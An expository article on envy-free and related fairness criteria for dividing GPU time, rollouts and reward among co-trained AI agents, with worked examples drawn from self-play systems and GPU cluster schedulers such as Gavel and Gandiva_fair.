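# Envy-free division of compute and reward among AI agents trained together

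## What is shared when AI agents are trained together, and what envy means

Envy-free division means splitting resources so that no recipient would do better with another's share. Economists and mathematicians developed the idea for people dividing goods or a cake. It also applies, at least in theory, to a laboratory that trains several AI systems from a single budget, because the laboratory has to decide how much time on GPUs and similar chips, how many evaluation runs and how much reward each system gets.

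An agent is a system in training that has its own objective and receives a share of the budget. Co-training means training several agents in the same run or from the same budget. A bundle, or share, is everything one agent receives. A valuation, or utility, is a function that gives how much a bundle is worth to an agent by that agent's own objective. It is hard to say whether a model in training really has such a function, but for now we can suppose that it does, for example because a developer can measure how fast the model trains on given hardware.

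### What co-trained agents compete for

The clearest cases of distinct objectives come from self-play, where one model sets tasks and another solves them. *SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026) starts two agents from the same language model. The Challenger writes open-ended tasks based on documents, the Solver answers them by searching Wikipedia, and a frozen copy of the original model grades the answers. The Solver's reward rises with its grade, so it does best by mastering every task. That outcome would be a failure for the Challenger, because its reward peaks when the Solver's average grade is exactly one half, and the part that depends on difficulty falls to zero if the Solver gets everything right or everything wrong.

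The agents share limited time on six H100 GPUs, most visibly in the form of rollouts. A rollout is one complete attempt by a model at a task. Kwan and colleagues gave each role 20 training steps per iteration, but the two roles' steps use different numbers of rollouts. A Challenger step uses 64 prompts and a Solver step uses 256, with eight rollouts per prompt, so the Challenger makes 512 attempts per step and the Solver makes 2,048. Scoring each of the Challenger's tasks takes another eight attempts by the Solver, which adds up to 4,096 rollouts per Challenger step. With these included, a Challenger step uses up to 4,608 rollouts, a little over twice as many as a Solver step, leaving out the rollouts used to filter tasks for the Solver. Two agents can therefore have equal shares in one unit and very unequal shares in another without anyone intending it.

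In *FlexMARL*, Jiang, Sang and colleagues (2026), from the retailer JD.com, Huawei and elsewhere, trained teams of language-model agents that help merchants run online shops. Accelerator time is the bottleneck in their system. In most of their tests, each agent has its own weights and updates them separately, but all the agents serve one business task, so their objectives overlap far more than a Challenger's and a Solver's do. When the team profiled this workload, a few core agents were handling over 76% of all rollout requests. Assigning fixed hardware to each agent left the chips only 18.8% utilised during training, because idle agents held capacity that busy ones needed.

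Evaluation runs become scarce when agents test each other's work. In *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a model in one role writes $n$ candidate programs for a problem and in another role writes $m$ unit tests, small checks that a program should pass. The training loop runs every program against every test, including $t$ tests already known to be correct, which comes to $n(m+t)$ executions. One more test costs $n$ extra runs and one more program costs $m+t$. Each role earns its own reward from the resulting grid of passes and failures. (The roles share one set of weights, so they are agents only in a loose sense.)

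Reward itself can also be scarce. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) trains a Challenger, a Solver and a Judge in one loop. If the Judge gives the Solver's answers to a task a mean score of $\bar r$, the Challenger earns $1-\bar r$ for that task, minus a penalty for repetition. Apart from penalties, each task carries one unit of reward, which the Judge's score divides between the Challenger and the Solver. In cooperative teams, reward is scarce because the team earns one joint result, and the credit must be divided among its members. According to *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* (2026), the developers of Kimi K2.5 freeze its sub-agents to avoid the difficulty of dividing credit.

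### How developers split budgets now

Methods for training agents together mostly divide compute by a schedule fixed in advance. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) describes a loop in which the challenger trains for 5 steps and then the solver for 10, for totals of 50 and 100 steps. The stated reason is efficiency, since one update changes the solver's ability too little to justify a new round of questions. Another default is an equal split. *Cross-Epoch Adaptive Rollout Optimization for RL Post-Training* (2026) describes the usual method in reinforcement learning for language models, which gives every prompt the same number of rollouts in each pass through the data, though this divides compute among prompts rather than agents.

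Newer infrastructure reallocates capacity during training. *Dr. MAS* (2026) puts all agents on one pool of GPUs instead of giving each agent its own. When the gap between the longest and shortest request queues passes a threshold, FlexMARL shifts model-serving capacity from the idle agent to the busy one, while keeping at least one copy of every agent running. It assigns training hardware to an agent only once enough experience has accumulated for that agent. Jiang and colleagues report that FlexMARL trains up to 7.3 times faster than a plain extension of single-agent software, and about 1.4 times faster on average than the best existing multi-agent framework. However, queue length measures how much work the pipeline sends to an agent, which may not reflect how much that agent's own objective would improve with more hardware.

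Two recent systems do estimate the benefit. ZEBRA, by Hamri and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *ZEBRA*, divides a money budget among the phases of a pipeline, such as planning, writing and refining a program. A language model guesses how many tokens each phase needs to reach about 50% and about 90% of its potential quality, and from these guesses the system fits a curve for phase $i$ as a function of its spending $x$:

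$$f_i(x) = a_i\,(1 - e^{-b_i x}).$$

The ceiling is $a_i$, and $b_i$ sets how quickly the phase approaches it. In the simpler version of the system, an algorithm looks for the split at which one more dollar would add the same amount of quality in any funded phase. A variant multiplies the phases' qualities instead of adding them.

On 150 programming tasks, with half the money an unconstrained run would spend, the better variant of ZEBRA kept 94.4% of unconstrained quality, while asking a language model to propose the split directly kept 88.1%. With 80% of the money, the best figures were 98.1% for ZEBRA and 94.3% for the language model. An even four-way split scored more than five points below ZEBRA, but on a question-answering pipeline the even split did just as well, and ZEBRA's own shares were close to even (31, 39 and 30%). Making the estimates added about a third to the cost at the tighter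 budget, which Hamri and Talgam-Cohen account for separately.

In FairSynergy, the agents are drones, cars or phones that share a cloud server, and each has its own accuracy. Each extra unit of compute goes to whichever agent gains most from it, until the gains level out (Oguzhan B., 2025, *FairSynergy*). For training, the system alternates between dividing compute this way and dividing the time available for labelling data. In simulations with randomly drawn fleets, Baser, Kale and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Resource Allocation for Fleet Intelligence*, found total accuracy up to 25% higher than under the baselines for inference (running finished models) and up to 11% higher for training. With 100 agents, the lead over a uniform split was 13% for inference and 51% for training.

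Both systems maximise a total. ZEBRA will give a phase nothing if the first dollar spent on it buys less than a dollar spent elsewhere, which is sensible because a phase, unlike an agent, has no objective of its own. Baser and colleagues nevertheless write that their optimum "indicates envyfreeness", and checking this claim requires the definition of envy-freeness.

### A running example and the basic definitions

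Take one slow GPU and one fast GPU, each available for one hour, and let both be divisible in time. Agent 1 trains at speed 1 on the slow GPU and speed 2 on the fast one. Agent 2 trains at speeds 1 and 5. An agent's speedup is how much faster it trains on a given type of GPU than on the slowest type, so the fast GPU's speedup is 2 for agent 1 and 5 for agent 2. If a bundle contains $s$ hours of the slow GPU and $f$ hours of the fast one, and each agent values the training it gets done, then

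$$v_1(s,f) = s + 2f, \qquad v_2(s,f) = s + 5f.$$

Agent 1 values the whole pool at 3 and agent 2 values it at 6.

In general there are $n$ agents and a pool $R$. Agent $i$ receives the bundle $A_i$ and has the valuation $v_i$.

| Term | Condition |
|---|---|
| Envy-free | $v_i(A_i) \ge v_i(A_j)$ for all agents $i$ and $j$ |
| Proportional | $v_i(A_i) \ge v_i(R)/n$ for every agent $i$ |
| Equal-value (or equitable) | $v_i(A_i) = v_j(A_j)$ for all agents $i$ and $j$ |
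| Identical split | every agent gets $1/n$ of each type of resource |
| Equal-size split | every agent gets the same total quantity, possibly of different types |
| Pareto efficient | no other split $B$ has $v_i(B_i) \ge v_i(A_i)$ for every agent and $v_i(B_i) > v_i(A_i)$ for at least one |

The identical split gives each agent half an hour on each GPU, worth 1.5 to agent 1 and 3 to agent 2. It is envy-free because the two bundles are the same, but it is not Pareto efficient. If agent 1 trades a quarter of an hour on the fast GPU for agent 2's half hour on the slow one, agent 1 has the full hour on the slow GPU and a quarter of an hour on the fast one, still worth 1.5. Agent 2 has three quarters of an hour on the fast GPU, worth 3.75 instead of 3, so the trade makes agent 2 better off without making agent 1 worse off. The new split is also envy-free, because agent 1 values agent 2's bundle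 at 1.5, the same as its own, and agent 2 values agent 1's bundle at only 2.25.

FairSynergy's rule is not envy-free. If there is a single resource and every agent always benefits from more of it, an agent with less envies any agent with more, so only an equal split is envy-free. FairSynergy's rule usually makes the shares unequal. It models the accuracy of an agent with no hardware of its own as compute raised to a power between 0 and 1, with higher powers for harder tasks. Suppose two such agents have powers 1/2 and 3/4 and share about 6.06 units. Their marginal gains are equal when the first gets 1 unit and the second about 5.06. The first agent's utility is then 1, but it would be 2.25 with the other share, so the first agent envies the second by any reading of the definition. The paper's experiments measure total and individual accuracy and include no test that would have detected this.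 The rule may well be the right one for a fleet whose owner cares about total accuracy.

### Where the criterion comes from

The usual history of envy-freeness, reflected in the references in Wikipedia's *Envy freeness*, starts with the book *Puzzle-Math* (1958), in which George Gamow and Marvin Stern asked how to cut a cake so that no one envies another's piece. Duncan Foley brought the criterion into economics in 1967 in an essay on resource allocation and the public sector. Bartkowiak, in *Envy-free is fair enough*, describes Foley's setting as an exchange economy with divisible goods, which is fairly close to dividing GPU hours. Varian (1974), in *Equity, envy, and efficiency*, then called an allocation fair when it is both envy-free and Pareto efficient.

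Heilmann and Wintein, in *No envy*, point to an earlier source, a 1930 Dutch article in which the economist Jan Tinbergen set out the criterion with graphs and equations. Tinbergen had apparently got the idea by asking his doctoral supervisor, Paul Ehrenfest, what fairness is. The article appeared only in Dutch, and economists abroad missed it. *No envy* also gives a simple reason why Varian paired the criterion with efficiency, which is that throwing the whole cake away leaves nobody envious. Switching off both GPUs would likewise leave no agent envious.

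Under the definition used in Feldman and Weiman's *Envy, Wealth, and Class Hierarchies*, a person does not envy another if he likes his own bundle at least as well as he would like the other's. The word "envy" is a little misleading, since the definition compares two numbers and involves no feeling. An agent can envy another in this sense without knowing what the other received, and a developer who knows the valuations can check for envy by comparing them. The theorems do not cover any resentment or rivalry between models.

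### Why envy-freeness is stronger than a fair fraction

A valuation is additive if the value of two separate pieces together is the sum of their values. Both valuations in the GPU example are additive. For such valuations, an envy-free split that hands out the entire pool is always proportional, and the proof takes one line of addition. Fix an agent $i$. Envy-freeness gives $v_i(A_i) \ge v_i(A_j)$ for each of the $n$ agents $j$, counting the trivial case $j=i$. Add up all $n$ inequalities:

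$$n\,v_i(A_i) \;\ge\; \sum_{j=1}^{n} v_i(A_j) \;=\; v_i(R).$$

Dividing by $n$ gives the proportional guarantee. The equality on the right depends on additivity and on every piece of the pool being in somebody's bundle.

With two agents, a proportional division is also envy-free, because an agent that values its own bundle at half the total or more must value the other bundle at half or less. With three agents, a proportional division can still leave envy. *Matching Upper and Lower Bounds on Discrete Envy-Free Cake Cutting* (Gasarch, 2026) gives an example in which Alice values her own piece at 7/18 of the cake, Bob's at 1/18 and Carol's at 10/18. Alice gets more than the 6/18 that proportionality guarantees, but she envies Carol. If Bob and Carol each value their own piece at a third or more, the division is proportional but not envy-free. Proportionality sets a minimum on how much Alice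 values her own piece, but it doesn't restrict how she values the split of the rest between Bob and Carol.

Additivity can fail for compute. If an agent's model is too large to train on one GPU but can train on two, each GPU alone is worth nothing to that agent, while the pair is worth a great deal. When two such agents get one GPU each, neither envies the other, but neither gets close to half the value of the pair. Additivity can also fail in the opposite direction, when extra hardware adds no value. *Envy-Free Allocation of Indivisible Goods under Leontief Preferences* (2026) gives the example of a cluster whose teams need GPUs, processor cores and memory in fixed ratios. Once the memory has run out, two leftover GPUs are useless to every team.

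### Comparing bundles without comparing agents

Every envy-freeness inequality has the same agent's valuation on both sides, so multiplying agent 2's valuation by ten does not change whether $v_2(A_2) \ge v_2(A_1)$ holds. The same is true of any transformation that preserves the agent's ranking of bundles, such as squaring positive values. Proportionality is also unaffected by multiplying a valuation by a positive constant, but squaring can change whether it holds, because it compares the value of an agent's bundle with a fraction of the total value.

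The equal-value condition compares one agent's number with another's, so whether it holds depends on the units. In the earlier split, agent 1 has the slow GPU and a quarter of the fast one, and agent 2 has the other three quarters. The bundles are worth 1.5 and 3.75 in hours of slow-GPU training, so agent 2 appears far ahead. Converting to hours of fast-GPU training divides agent 1's figure by 2 and agent 2's by 5, which gives 0.75 for both and makes the split equal. As fractions of what each agent would get from the whole pool, the values are 0.5 and 0.625. Nothing in the hardware settles which units to use, but the split is envy-free under all three.

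This matters more for trained agents than it might for people, because the scale of a reward is often an arbitrary choice in the code. SCOPE, for example, trains with GRPO, which compares attempts at the same task by subtracting the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and dividing by the standard deviation. Multiplying all of one agent's rewards by ten leaves the normalised figures unchanged, so the agent trains as it did before. That change of scale would affect a rule that equalised raw reward across agents, but not a test for envy.

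Envy-freeness ignores scale. If agent 2 learned a thousand times more slowly on both GPUs, its comparisons between bundles would not change, so a split that left it with almost no progress could still be envy-free. A developer who wants to avoid that outcome has to choose a common unit and compare the agents with each other.

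## Which kinds of equal share cause envy

Shares can be equal in the hardware they contain, the quantity of it, or what agents get out of it. The table applies five meanings of "equal" to the pool of one slow and one fast GPU. Agent 1 values a bundle of $s$ slow and $f$ fast GPUs at $s+2f$, and agent 2 values it at $s+5f$.

| What is equal | Agent 1 gets | Agent 2 gets | Agent 1 values its own and the other bundle at | Agent 2 values its own and the other bundle at | Who envies |
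|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bundles themselves | half of each GPU | half of each GPU | 1.5 and 1.5 | 3 and 3 | nobody |
| The number of GPUs | slow GPU | fast GPU | 1 and 2 | 5 and 1 | agent 1 |
| The training done | slow GPU, 4/7 of fast | 3/7 of fast | 2.14 and 0.86 | 2.14 and 3.86 | agent 2 |
| The fraction of the pool's value | slow GPU, 1/3 of fast | 2/3 of fast | 1.67 and 1.33 | 3.33 and 2.67 | nobody |
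| The starting bundles, before a trade | slow GPU, 5/14 of fast | 9/14 of fast | 1.71 and 1.29 | 3.21 and 2.79 | nobody |

With a third agent, the rules in the last two rows can cause envy as well.

### Identical bundles and equal amounts

Identical bundles never cause envy, whatever the agents want, because swapping them changes nothing. This holds even if the agents' valuations are unknown or not additive. *Fair Allocation Rules* (Thomson, 2007), a survey of the economics of fairness, uses this to show that an envy-free division of divisible goods always exists.

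Making bundles identical takes some care in a cluster. *Themis*, which describes a scheduler for GPU clusters, points out that the speed of a training job depends on where its GPUs sit relative to each other. Four GPUs in one server are therefore a different bundle from four GPUs spread across four servers. Gavel, the scheduler that Narayanan, Santhanam and colleagues (2020) present in *Heterogeneity-Aware Cluster Scheduling Policies for Deep Learning Workloads*, can treat the two arrangements as separate types of hardware. An identical split would then give every agent the same amount of each type.

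Equal amounts of different hardware are another matter. If each agent gets one GPU, the agent with the slow one envies the other, whichever way round the developer assigns them. More generally, suppose every agent gets $c$ hours in total and agent $i$ has a speedup $k_i$ greater than 1 on the fast GPU. Then

$$v_i = s + k_i f = c + (k_i - 1)f.$$

Since $c$ is the same for everyone, only the hours on the fast GPU matter, and every agent wants more of them. An equal-size split of two GPU types is therefore envy-free only if it is also the identical split.

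Narayanan and colleagues measured a nearly tenfold speedup for ResNet-50, an image classifier, when it moved from an old K80 GPU to a newer V100, but only a twofold speedup for A3C, a reinforcement-learning model. Because the speedups differ so much, they reject equal GPU counts as a standard of fairness.

Equal-size splits can avoid envy if the agents disagree about which hardware is better, but such disagreement seems to be rare. In *Balancing Efficiency and Fairness in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters for Deep Learning*, Chaudhary, Ramjee and colleagues (2020) timed seven models on four types of GPU. All seven were slowest on the K80 and fastest on the V100. Six models ran faster on the P100 than on the P40, while DCGAN, an image generator, ran slightly faster on the P40 (4.34 times its K80 speed, compared with 4.31 times on the P100). If that small difference is real, a developer could give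 DCGAN the P40 and another model the P100 without causing envy.

### More compute for a harder task

Suppose all the GPUs are the same and every agent gains from more time on them. As with FairSynergy's single resource, any agent with less time envies any agent with more, so the only envy-free split gives every agent the same amount of time. This is true however difficult the tasks are, so giving extra compute to an agent with a harder task always causes envy in the agents that did not get it.

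Suppose two agents share ten hours of compute. The first completes a unit of training per hour, while the second has a harder task and needs four hours per unit. If each gets five hours, the first completes 5 units and the second 1.25. To equalize their output, a developer has to give the first agent two hours and the second eight, so that each completes 2 units. The first agent would then envy the second, because it could complete 8 units with the second agent's share.

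The argument fails once an agent has stopped improving. If the first agent learns nothing after its second hour, eight hours are worth no more to it than two, and the unequal split is envy-free. A developer therefore causes no envy by moving compute to the hard task only after the agent on the easy task has stopped improving. But that agent must have stopped completely, because any gain from a swap, however small, counts as envy under the definition.

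There are good reasons to give the extra compute anyway. In *On No-Envy and Fair Allocations in General Equilibrium Theory*, Hervés-Beloso, Khan and Moreno-Garcia (2025) note that a division with some envy can be far more productive than one without. They also object that a rule against envy ignores what people have contributed and may encourage free-riding. Their point about productivity concerns people in an economy, but it applies easily to a laboratory, which usually wants a working system more than a balanced one. In SCOPE, for example, giving the Challenger and the Solver equal rollouts per step would mean writing fewer tasks, scoring them less reliably, or spending rollouts on the Solver that it may not need.

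Hervés-Beloso and colleagues propose a compromise in which envy counts only between people who started with the same resources. By analogy, a developer could compare only agents whose tasks are equally hard. Cluster schedulers do something similar when they let an operator give some users more weight than others. But whoever decides which agents are comparable can excuse almost any split.

### Equal value

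Equal-value splits are tempting because they seem to look past the hardware to the results. In the running example, suppose agent 1 gets the slow GPU and a fraction $x$ of the fast one. The two agents complete the same amount of training when

$$1 + 2x = 5(1-x),$$

which gives $x = 4/7$ and a value of $15/7$ for both. With agent 1's bundle, agent 2 would get $1 + 5 \cdot 4/7 = 27/7$, or 80% more. Inefficiency isn't the cause, since no other split would help one agent without hurting the other. Agent 2 trains faster than agent 1 on the fast GPU, so this rule gives it less hardware, and it ends up well below the 3 it would have had under the identical split.

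If the developer instead equalises the fraction of the pool's value that each agent receives, the condition is

$$\frac{1+2x}{3} = \frac{5(1-x)}{6},$$

so $x = 1/3$, both agents get 5/9 of the pool's value, and neither envies the other. With two agents and additive valuations, an efficient split of this kind is always envy-free. The identical split already gives each agent half the pool's value, so an efficient split that keeps the fractions equal must give each at least half, and an agent with half or more cannot prefer what is left.

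Gavel applies much the same rule to clusters shared by many jobs. For each job it computes the training speed under a proposed split, divides by the speed under an equal split of every GPU type, and then looks for the split that makes the lowest of these ratios as high as possible:

$$\max_X \min_m \frac{\text{throughput}(m, X)}{\text{throughput}(m, X^{\text{equal}})}.$$

Mo, Xu and Lau (2024), in *Optimal Resource Efficiency with Fairness in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters*, argue that Gavel causes envy. They were promoting a rival scheduler, OEF, so the charge needs checking, but the example they use also appears in Gavel's own paper. One K80 and one V100 serve three jobs, whose speedups on the V100 are 4, 3 and 2. Narayanan and colleagues give this solution, which the last column restates in exact fractions:

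| Job | Speedup on V100 | Share of V100 | Share of K80 | Exact shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.45 | 0 | 5/11 and 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 5/11 and 1/11 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 1/11 and 10/11 |

Every job runs about 9% faster than it would under the identical split. But job 1 has everything job 0 has plus some K80 time, so job 0 envies it. Job 0 trains at 1.82 and would train at 1.91 with job 1's share, a gain of 5%. Narayanan and colleagues show that Gavel's policies have the sharing incentive, and that the fair-share policies are Pareto efficient with an extra step, but they do not list envy-freeness among the policies' properties.

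Mo and colleagues also say that Gavel is not Pareto efficient, but whether that is true depends on the setting. They suggest a trade that would speed up one user without slowing anyone else down, but it would leave another user with 1.045 GPUs on average. Gavel rules that out because it lets a job run on only one of these GPUs at a time. A user with dozens of jobs could accept the trade, but an agent that trains as a single job might not be able to.

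Lifting that restriction would not remove the envy. The pool is worth 5 to job 0 and the whole V100 is worth 4, so job 0 needs $5r/4$ of the V100 to get a fraction $r$ of the pool's value from that GPU alone. Job 1 needs $4r/3$, which is more. The job that depends most on the fast GPU therefore needs the least of it to reach the common fraction. Without the restriction, the only efficient split that equalises the fractions gives 45.9% of the V100 to job 0 and 49.0% to job 1, so job 0 envies job 1. With these three valuations, no split can be efficient, envy-free and equal in this sense.

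Gavel's solution makes each job exactly as well off as it would be with 4/11 of both GPUs, although three such bundles would require more hardware than there is. In 1978 Elisha Pazner and David Schmeidler proposed judging a division by whether each agent finds its share exactly as good as the same hypothetical bundle, a criterion they called egalitarian-equivalence. Thomson explains that when this bundle is a fraction of the whole pool, as it is here, efficient divisions between two agents are envy-free under standard assumptions. With three agents, however, one can end up with more of everything than another.

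Other schedulers measure fairness by when jobs finish. Themis compares each job's finishing time with the time it would have needed on its own fraction of the cluster. *Fast and Fair Training for Deep Learning in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (Mo, Xu and Lau, 2025) reports improving this kind of fairness by a factor of more than 2.2 over earlier systems. The measure compares each job only with its own baseline, so a good score does not rule out envy.

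### Equal value without envy when items are indivisible

If compute is divisible and valuations are scaled so that the whole pool is worth the same to every agent, an identical split is envy-free and equal in value, though it may be inefficient. Whole machines and evaluation slots may not allow an identical split. Hosseini, Xia and colleagues (2026) ask in *Simultaneous Envy and Equitability Guarantees* whether weaker versions of the two conditions can hold together. Under EF1, an agent may envy another, but removing a single item from the envied bundle must end the envy. Under EQ1, the matching condition for equal value, an agent may get less value than another, but removing a single item from the other's bundle must close the gap.

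Two agents can always have both if their valuations are additive and scaled in this way. The method is to hand out the items one at a time. At each step, the agent with less value so far takes the item whose value to it most exceeds its value to the other agent. Say agent 1 finishes behind, and let $g$ be the last item agent 2 took. Agent 2 was not ahead when it took $g$, so

$$v_1(A_1) \ge v_2(A_2 \setminus g) \ge v_1(A_2 \setminus g).$$

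The first inequality is EQ1. The second holds because, under this method, each agent always values its own bundle at least as highly as the other agent values that bundle. Together, the two inequalities imply EF1.

Without the scaling, a split that satisfies both EF1 and EQ1 may not exist. If one agent values each of four items at 1 and the other values each at 0, EF1 requires the first agent to get at least two. Even after removing one of those, the first agent has more value than the second, so EQ1 fails. Without scaling, even deciding whether a suitable split exists is NP-hard for two agents, so no fast method for every case is known or expected.

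With three agents, scaling is no longer enough. Hosseini and colleagues give a general construction, shown here with six items. Agents 1 and 2 both value the same item at 1 and the other five at 0.01 each. Agent 3 values all six at 0.175 each, so every agent's total is 1.05. Either agent 1 or agent 2 must miss the item worth 1 and end up with at most 0.05. EQ1 then limits agent 3 to a single item, because with two it would still have 0.175 after one was removed. The other five items go to agents 1 and 2, so one of them gets at least three. Even after one item is removed from that bundle, agent 3 values the rest at 0.35 or more, at least twice the value of its own, so EF1 fails.

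The conflict is milder when each item is either useful to an agent or worthless to it. An evaluation slot might be like this if it tests a skill that only some of the agents are learning. Hosseini and colleagues prove that both conditions can hold for up to seven agents if every agent can use the same number of items. Their method first brings every agent to nearly the same number of useful items. It then gives any useful items left over to agents that cannot use them, which wastes those items but keeps the shares nearly equal.

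The guarantee fails for larger groups. The paper's counterexample has 113 agents and 341 items. Each item is labeled with a string of five binary digits that are not all zeros. There are 31 such strings, and each one labels 11 items. Each agent also has one of these strings. One string is shared by 83 agents, and each of the other 30 strings belongs to one agent. An agent values an item at 1 if the number of positions where both their strings have a 1 is even, and at 0 otherwise. Each agent therefore values exactly 165 items at 1.

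The 83 matching agents all want the same 165 items. Giving each of them two would take 166, so at least one gets no more than one useful item, and under EQ1 no agent can then have more than two. For any four items, some agent values all four, because finding one means solving four parity equations in five binary unknowns, and such a system always has a solution other than all zeros. If one bundle held those four items, that agent would still value at least three items in it after one was removed, but at most two in its own bundle, which violates EF1. Each bundle can therefore contain at most three items, so the 113 bundles hold at most 339, and no division of all 341 items satisfies both EQ1 and EF1.

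Nobody yet knows whether the guarantee holds for groups of 8 to 112 agents. *Equitable Allocations of Indivisible Goods* (2019) shows that EF1, EQ1 and Pareto efficiency can be incompatible even if every agent attaches some value to every item. But if each item is either useful or useless to each agent, an efficient split that gives every agent exactly equal value is always envy-free.

When the two conditions conflict, envy-freeness seems easier to defend for AI agents because it doesn't need a common scale. The results for two agents and for up to seven agents both assume such a scale.

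### An equal start followed by trade

An identical split is often inefficient, and agents can improve on it by trading, but with three agents trade can create envy. Two of them can trade in a way that leaves the third preferring one of the new bundles. With two agents and additive valuations, the result stays envy-free because voluntary trade leaves both at least as well off, so each still values its own bundle at half the pool or more.

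Allan Feldman and Alan Kirman proved in 1974 that agents who start with equal shares can still envy each other after trading as far as they can. In Hervés-Beloso and colleagues' restatement, envy can remain in the core relative to equal division. A split is in this core if no group of agents could pool its members' equal shares and redivide them so that at least one member is better off and none is worse off. Thomson describes envy in the core as the rule rather than the exception, because agents with the same preferences often end up with bundles that are not equally good. Under further assumptions, the envy disappears if the economy contains enough copies of every agent.

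Gandiva_fair, the scheduler built by Chaudhary and colleagues at Microsoft Research India, automates this kind of trade between the human users of a cluster. Each user with the same priority starts with an equal share of every GPU type, and the system measures how much each user's jobs speed up on faster hardware. It then swaps slow GPUs from the user with the highest speedup for fast GPUs from the user with the lowest. Each fast GPU trades for a number of slow ones equal to the second-highest speedup or, if no other user is bidding, to the midpoint between the two traders' speedups. The system can undo trades when a job's speedup changes during training.

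In the paper's example, three users share 60 K80s and 12 V100s, and their jobs run 1.25, 5 and 6.25 times as fast on a V100 as on a K80. Each user starts with 20 K80s and 4 V100s. The first user then sells all 4 V100s to the third for 20 K80s, or 5 K80s per V100. Measured in K80s, the users' speeds go from 25, 40 and 45 to 40, 40 and 50, and no user envies another. The second user, who did not trade, values all three bundles equally.

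Mo and colleagues found a case that turns out differently, with one slow and one fast GPU and speedups of 2, 3 and 4. Their paper reports only the rounded outcome, but the pricing rule in Gandiva_fair's own paper reproduces it:

1. Each user starts with a third of each GPU.
2. User 3 buys from user 1 at a price of 3, which is user 2's speedup. Its third of the slow GPU pays for 1/9 of the fast one, so it now has 4/9 of the fast GPU.
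3. User 2 buys from user 1. User 3 has no slow GPU time left to bid with, so the price is halfway between 2 and 3. At 2.5, user 2's third of the slow GPU pays for 2/15 of the fast one, which brings its share to 7/15.

User 3 therefore has about 0.44 of the fast GPU and user 2 has about 0.47. Mo and colleagues calculate user 3's training speed as 1.76 from these rounded shares, and note that user 3 prefers user 2's share. With exact shares, user 3 trains at 1.78 and would train 5% faster, at 1.87, with user 2's share. User 3 started with the same bundle as user 2 and made the same kind of trade, but at a worse rate. No group of these users could do better by withdrawing with its original thirds, so this is also an instance of Feldman and Kirman's result.

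So the criticism is correct, although Gandiva_fair doesn't guarantee freedom from envy. It guarantees each user at least the performance of a fixed share, and all three users get that. The envy is also mild compared with the 80% in the equal-value example. Applying the mechanism to co-trained agents would take some care, because it was designed for users who each run many similar jobs and can spread them over whatever hardware they get in a trade.

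Mo and colleagues also show how to divide the same two GPUs without envy. User 1 takes the slow GPU, and the other two users each get half of the fast one. Their speeds are then 1, 1.5 and 2. The total is 4.5, compared with about 4.36 under Gandiva_fair, but User 1's speed falls from 1.18 to 1, the same as before any trade.

This split corresponds to a single price for everybody of two slow hours per fast hour. At that price the three bundles cost the same, as do the bundles in Gandiva_fair's example at a price of 5. Feldman and Weiman prove that in a market equilibrium nobody envies a person whose bundle costs no more than their own. Each person has chosen the best bundle they could afford, and they could have afforded the other one. In an equal-budget market, all agents have the same amount to spend at the same prices, so no agent envies another.

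## Splitting compute that can be divided finely

### Equal budgets and common prices

An equal-budget market can run inside a training cluster without real money. A developer gives each agent one token and sets a price for every type of hardware, and each agent picks the bundle it values most from those that cost at most one token. If the agents' choices add up to exactly the hardware available, the prices clear the market. Economists call the result competitive equilibrium from equal incomes, and *(Almost Full) EFX Exists for Four Agents (and Beyond)* (2021) credits the idea to Varian's 1974 paper.

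No agent envies another in such a market, because every bundle costs at most one token and each agent has the best bundle that one token can buy. This holds even if valuations are not additive. The market also satisfies the sharing incentive, meaning that each agent likes its bundle at least as much as an equal share of the pool. If $n$ agents spend $n$ tokens on the whole pool, then $1/n$ of every type of hardware costs one token, so each agent could have bought that share instead. *Competitive Equilibrium For Almost All Incomes* (2017) derives several fairness guarantees by comparing prices and budgets, and one of them holds even when the budgets are only roughly equal.

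The outcome is also Pareto efficient, as long as every agent always wants more. A bundle that an agent prefers to its own must cost more than one token, and a bundle it likes equally well must cost at least one. A split that made some agent better off and none worse off would therefore cost more than $n$ tokens in total, but the whole pool costs only $n$.

In the running example, two agents each spend one token on a slow GPU and a fast GPU, so the prices of the two GPUs add up to 2. If the fast GPU cost less than twice as much as the slow one, neither agent would buy the slow one. If it cost more than twice as much, the slow GPU would cost less than 2/3 of a token, and Agent 1 would spend its whole token on slow GPU time and try to buy more than exists. So the fast GPU must cost twice as much, which makes the prices 2/3 and 4/3 of a token. Agent 2 buys three quarters of the fast GPU. Agent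 1 buys the slow GPU and spends the rest of its token on the remaining quarter of the fast one.

The agents train at speeds 1.5 and 3.75, compared with 1.5 and 3 under the identical split, so agent 2 gets the whole gain. Agent 1 could have the slow GPU and anything from 25% to 40% of the fast one, and the split would still be efficient and envy-free. The market split gives agent 1 only 25%, the worst share in that range for it. A developer with only two agents might prefer to equalise the fraction of the pool's value that each receives, which gives speeds of 1.67 and 3.33.

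With three agents, that rule can cause envy, so the case for the market is stronger. For the three jobs in Gavel's example, with speedups of 4, 3 and 2, the market prices are 1 for the slow GPU and 2 for the fast one. The first two jobs each get half of the fast GPU, the third gets the slow one, and no job envies another.

### Maximising the product of utilities

A developer who knows the valuations can often find the market outcome without searching for prices, by choosing the split that maximises the product of the agents' values. This product is known as Nash welfare. In the running example, if agent 1 gets the slow GPU and a fraction $x$ of the fast one, the product is

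$$(1+2x)\cdot 5(1-x),$$

which is largest at $x = 1/4$, the market's answer. Multiplying one agent's valuation by ten multiplies every possible product by ten and leaves the best split unchanged, so the rule needs no common scale.

The prices come out of the maximisation. Let $v_{ig}$ be agent $i$'s value for one unit of resource $g$, and set

$$p_g = \max_i \frac{v_{ig}}{v_i(A_i)}.$$

When the product is at its maximum, only agents with the highest ratio receive any of resource $g$, since otherwise moving a sliver of it to such an agent would raise the product. If $A_{ig}$ is the amount of $g$ in agent $i$'s bundle, its total cost is

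$$\sum_g p_g A_{ig} = \frac{\sum_g v_{ig}A_{ig}}{v_i(A_i)} = 1.$$

Every agent therefore spends exactly one token, and no resource offers it more value per token than the ones it bought. *Dividing goods and bads under additive utilities* (2016) proves this equivalence for additive valuations. *Competitive division of a mixed manna* (2017) extends it to concave valuations that are homogeneous, meaning that doubling a bundle doubles its value.

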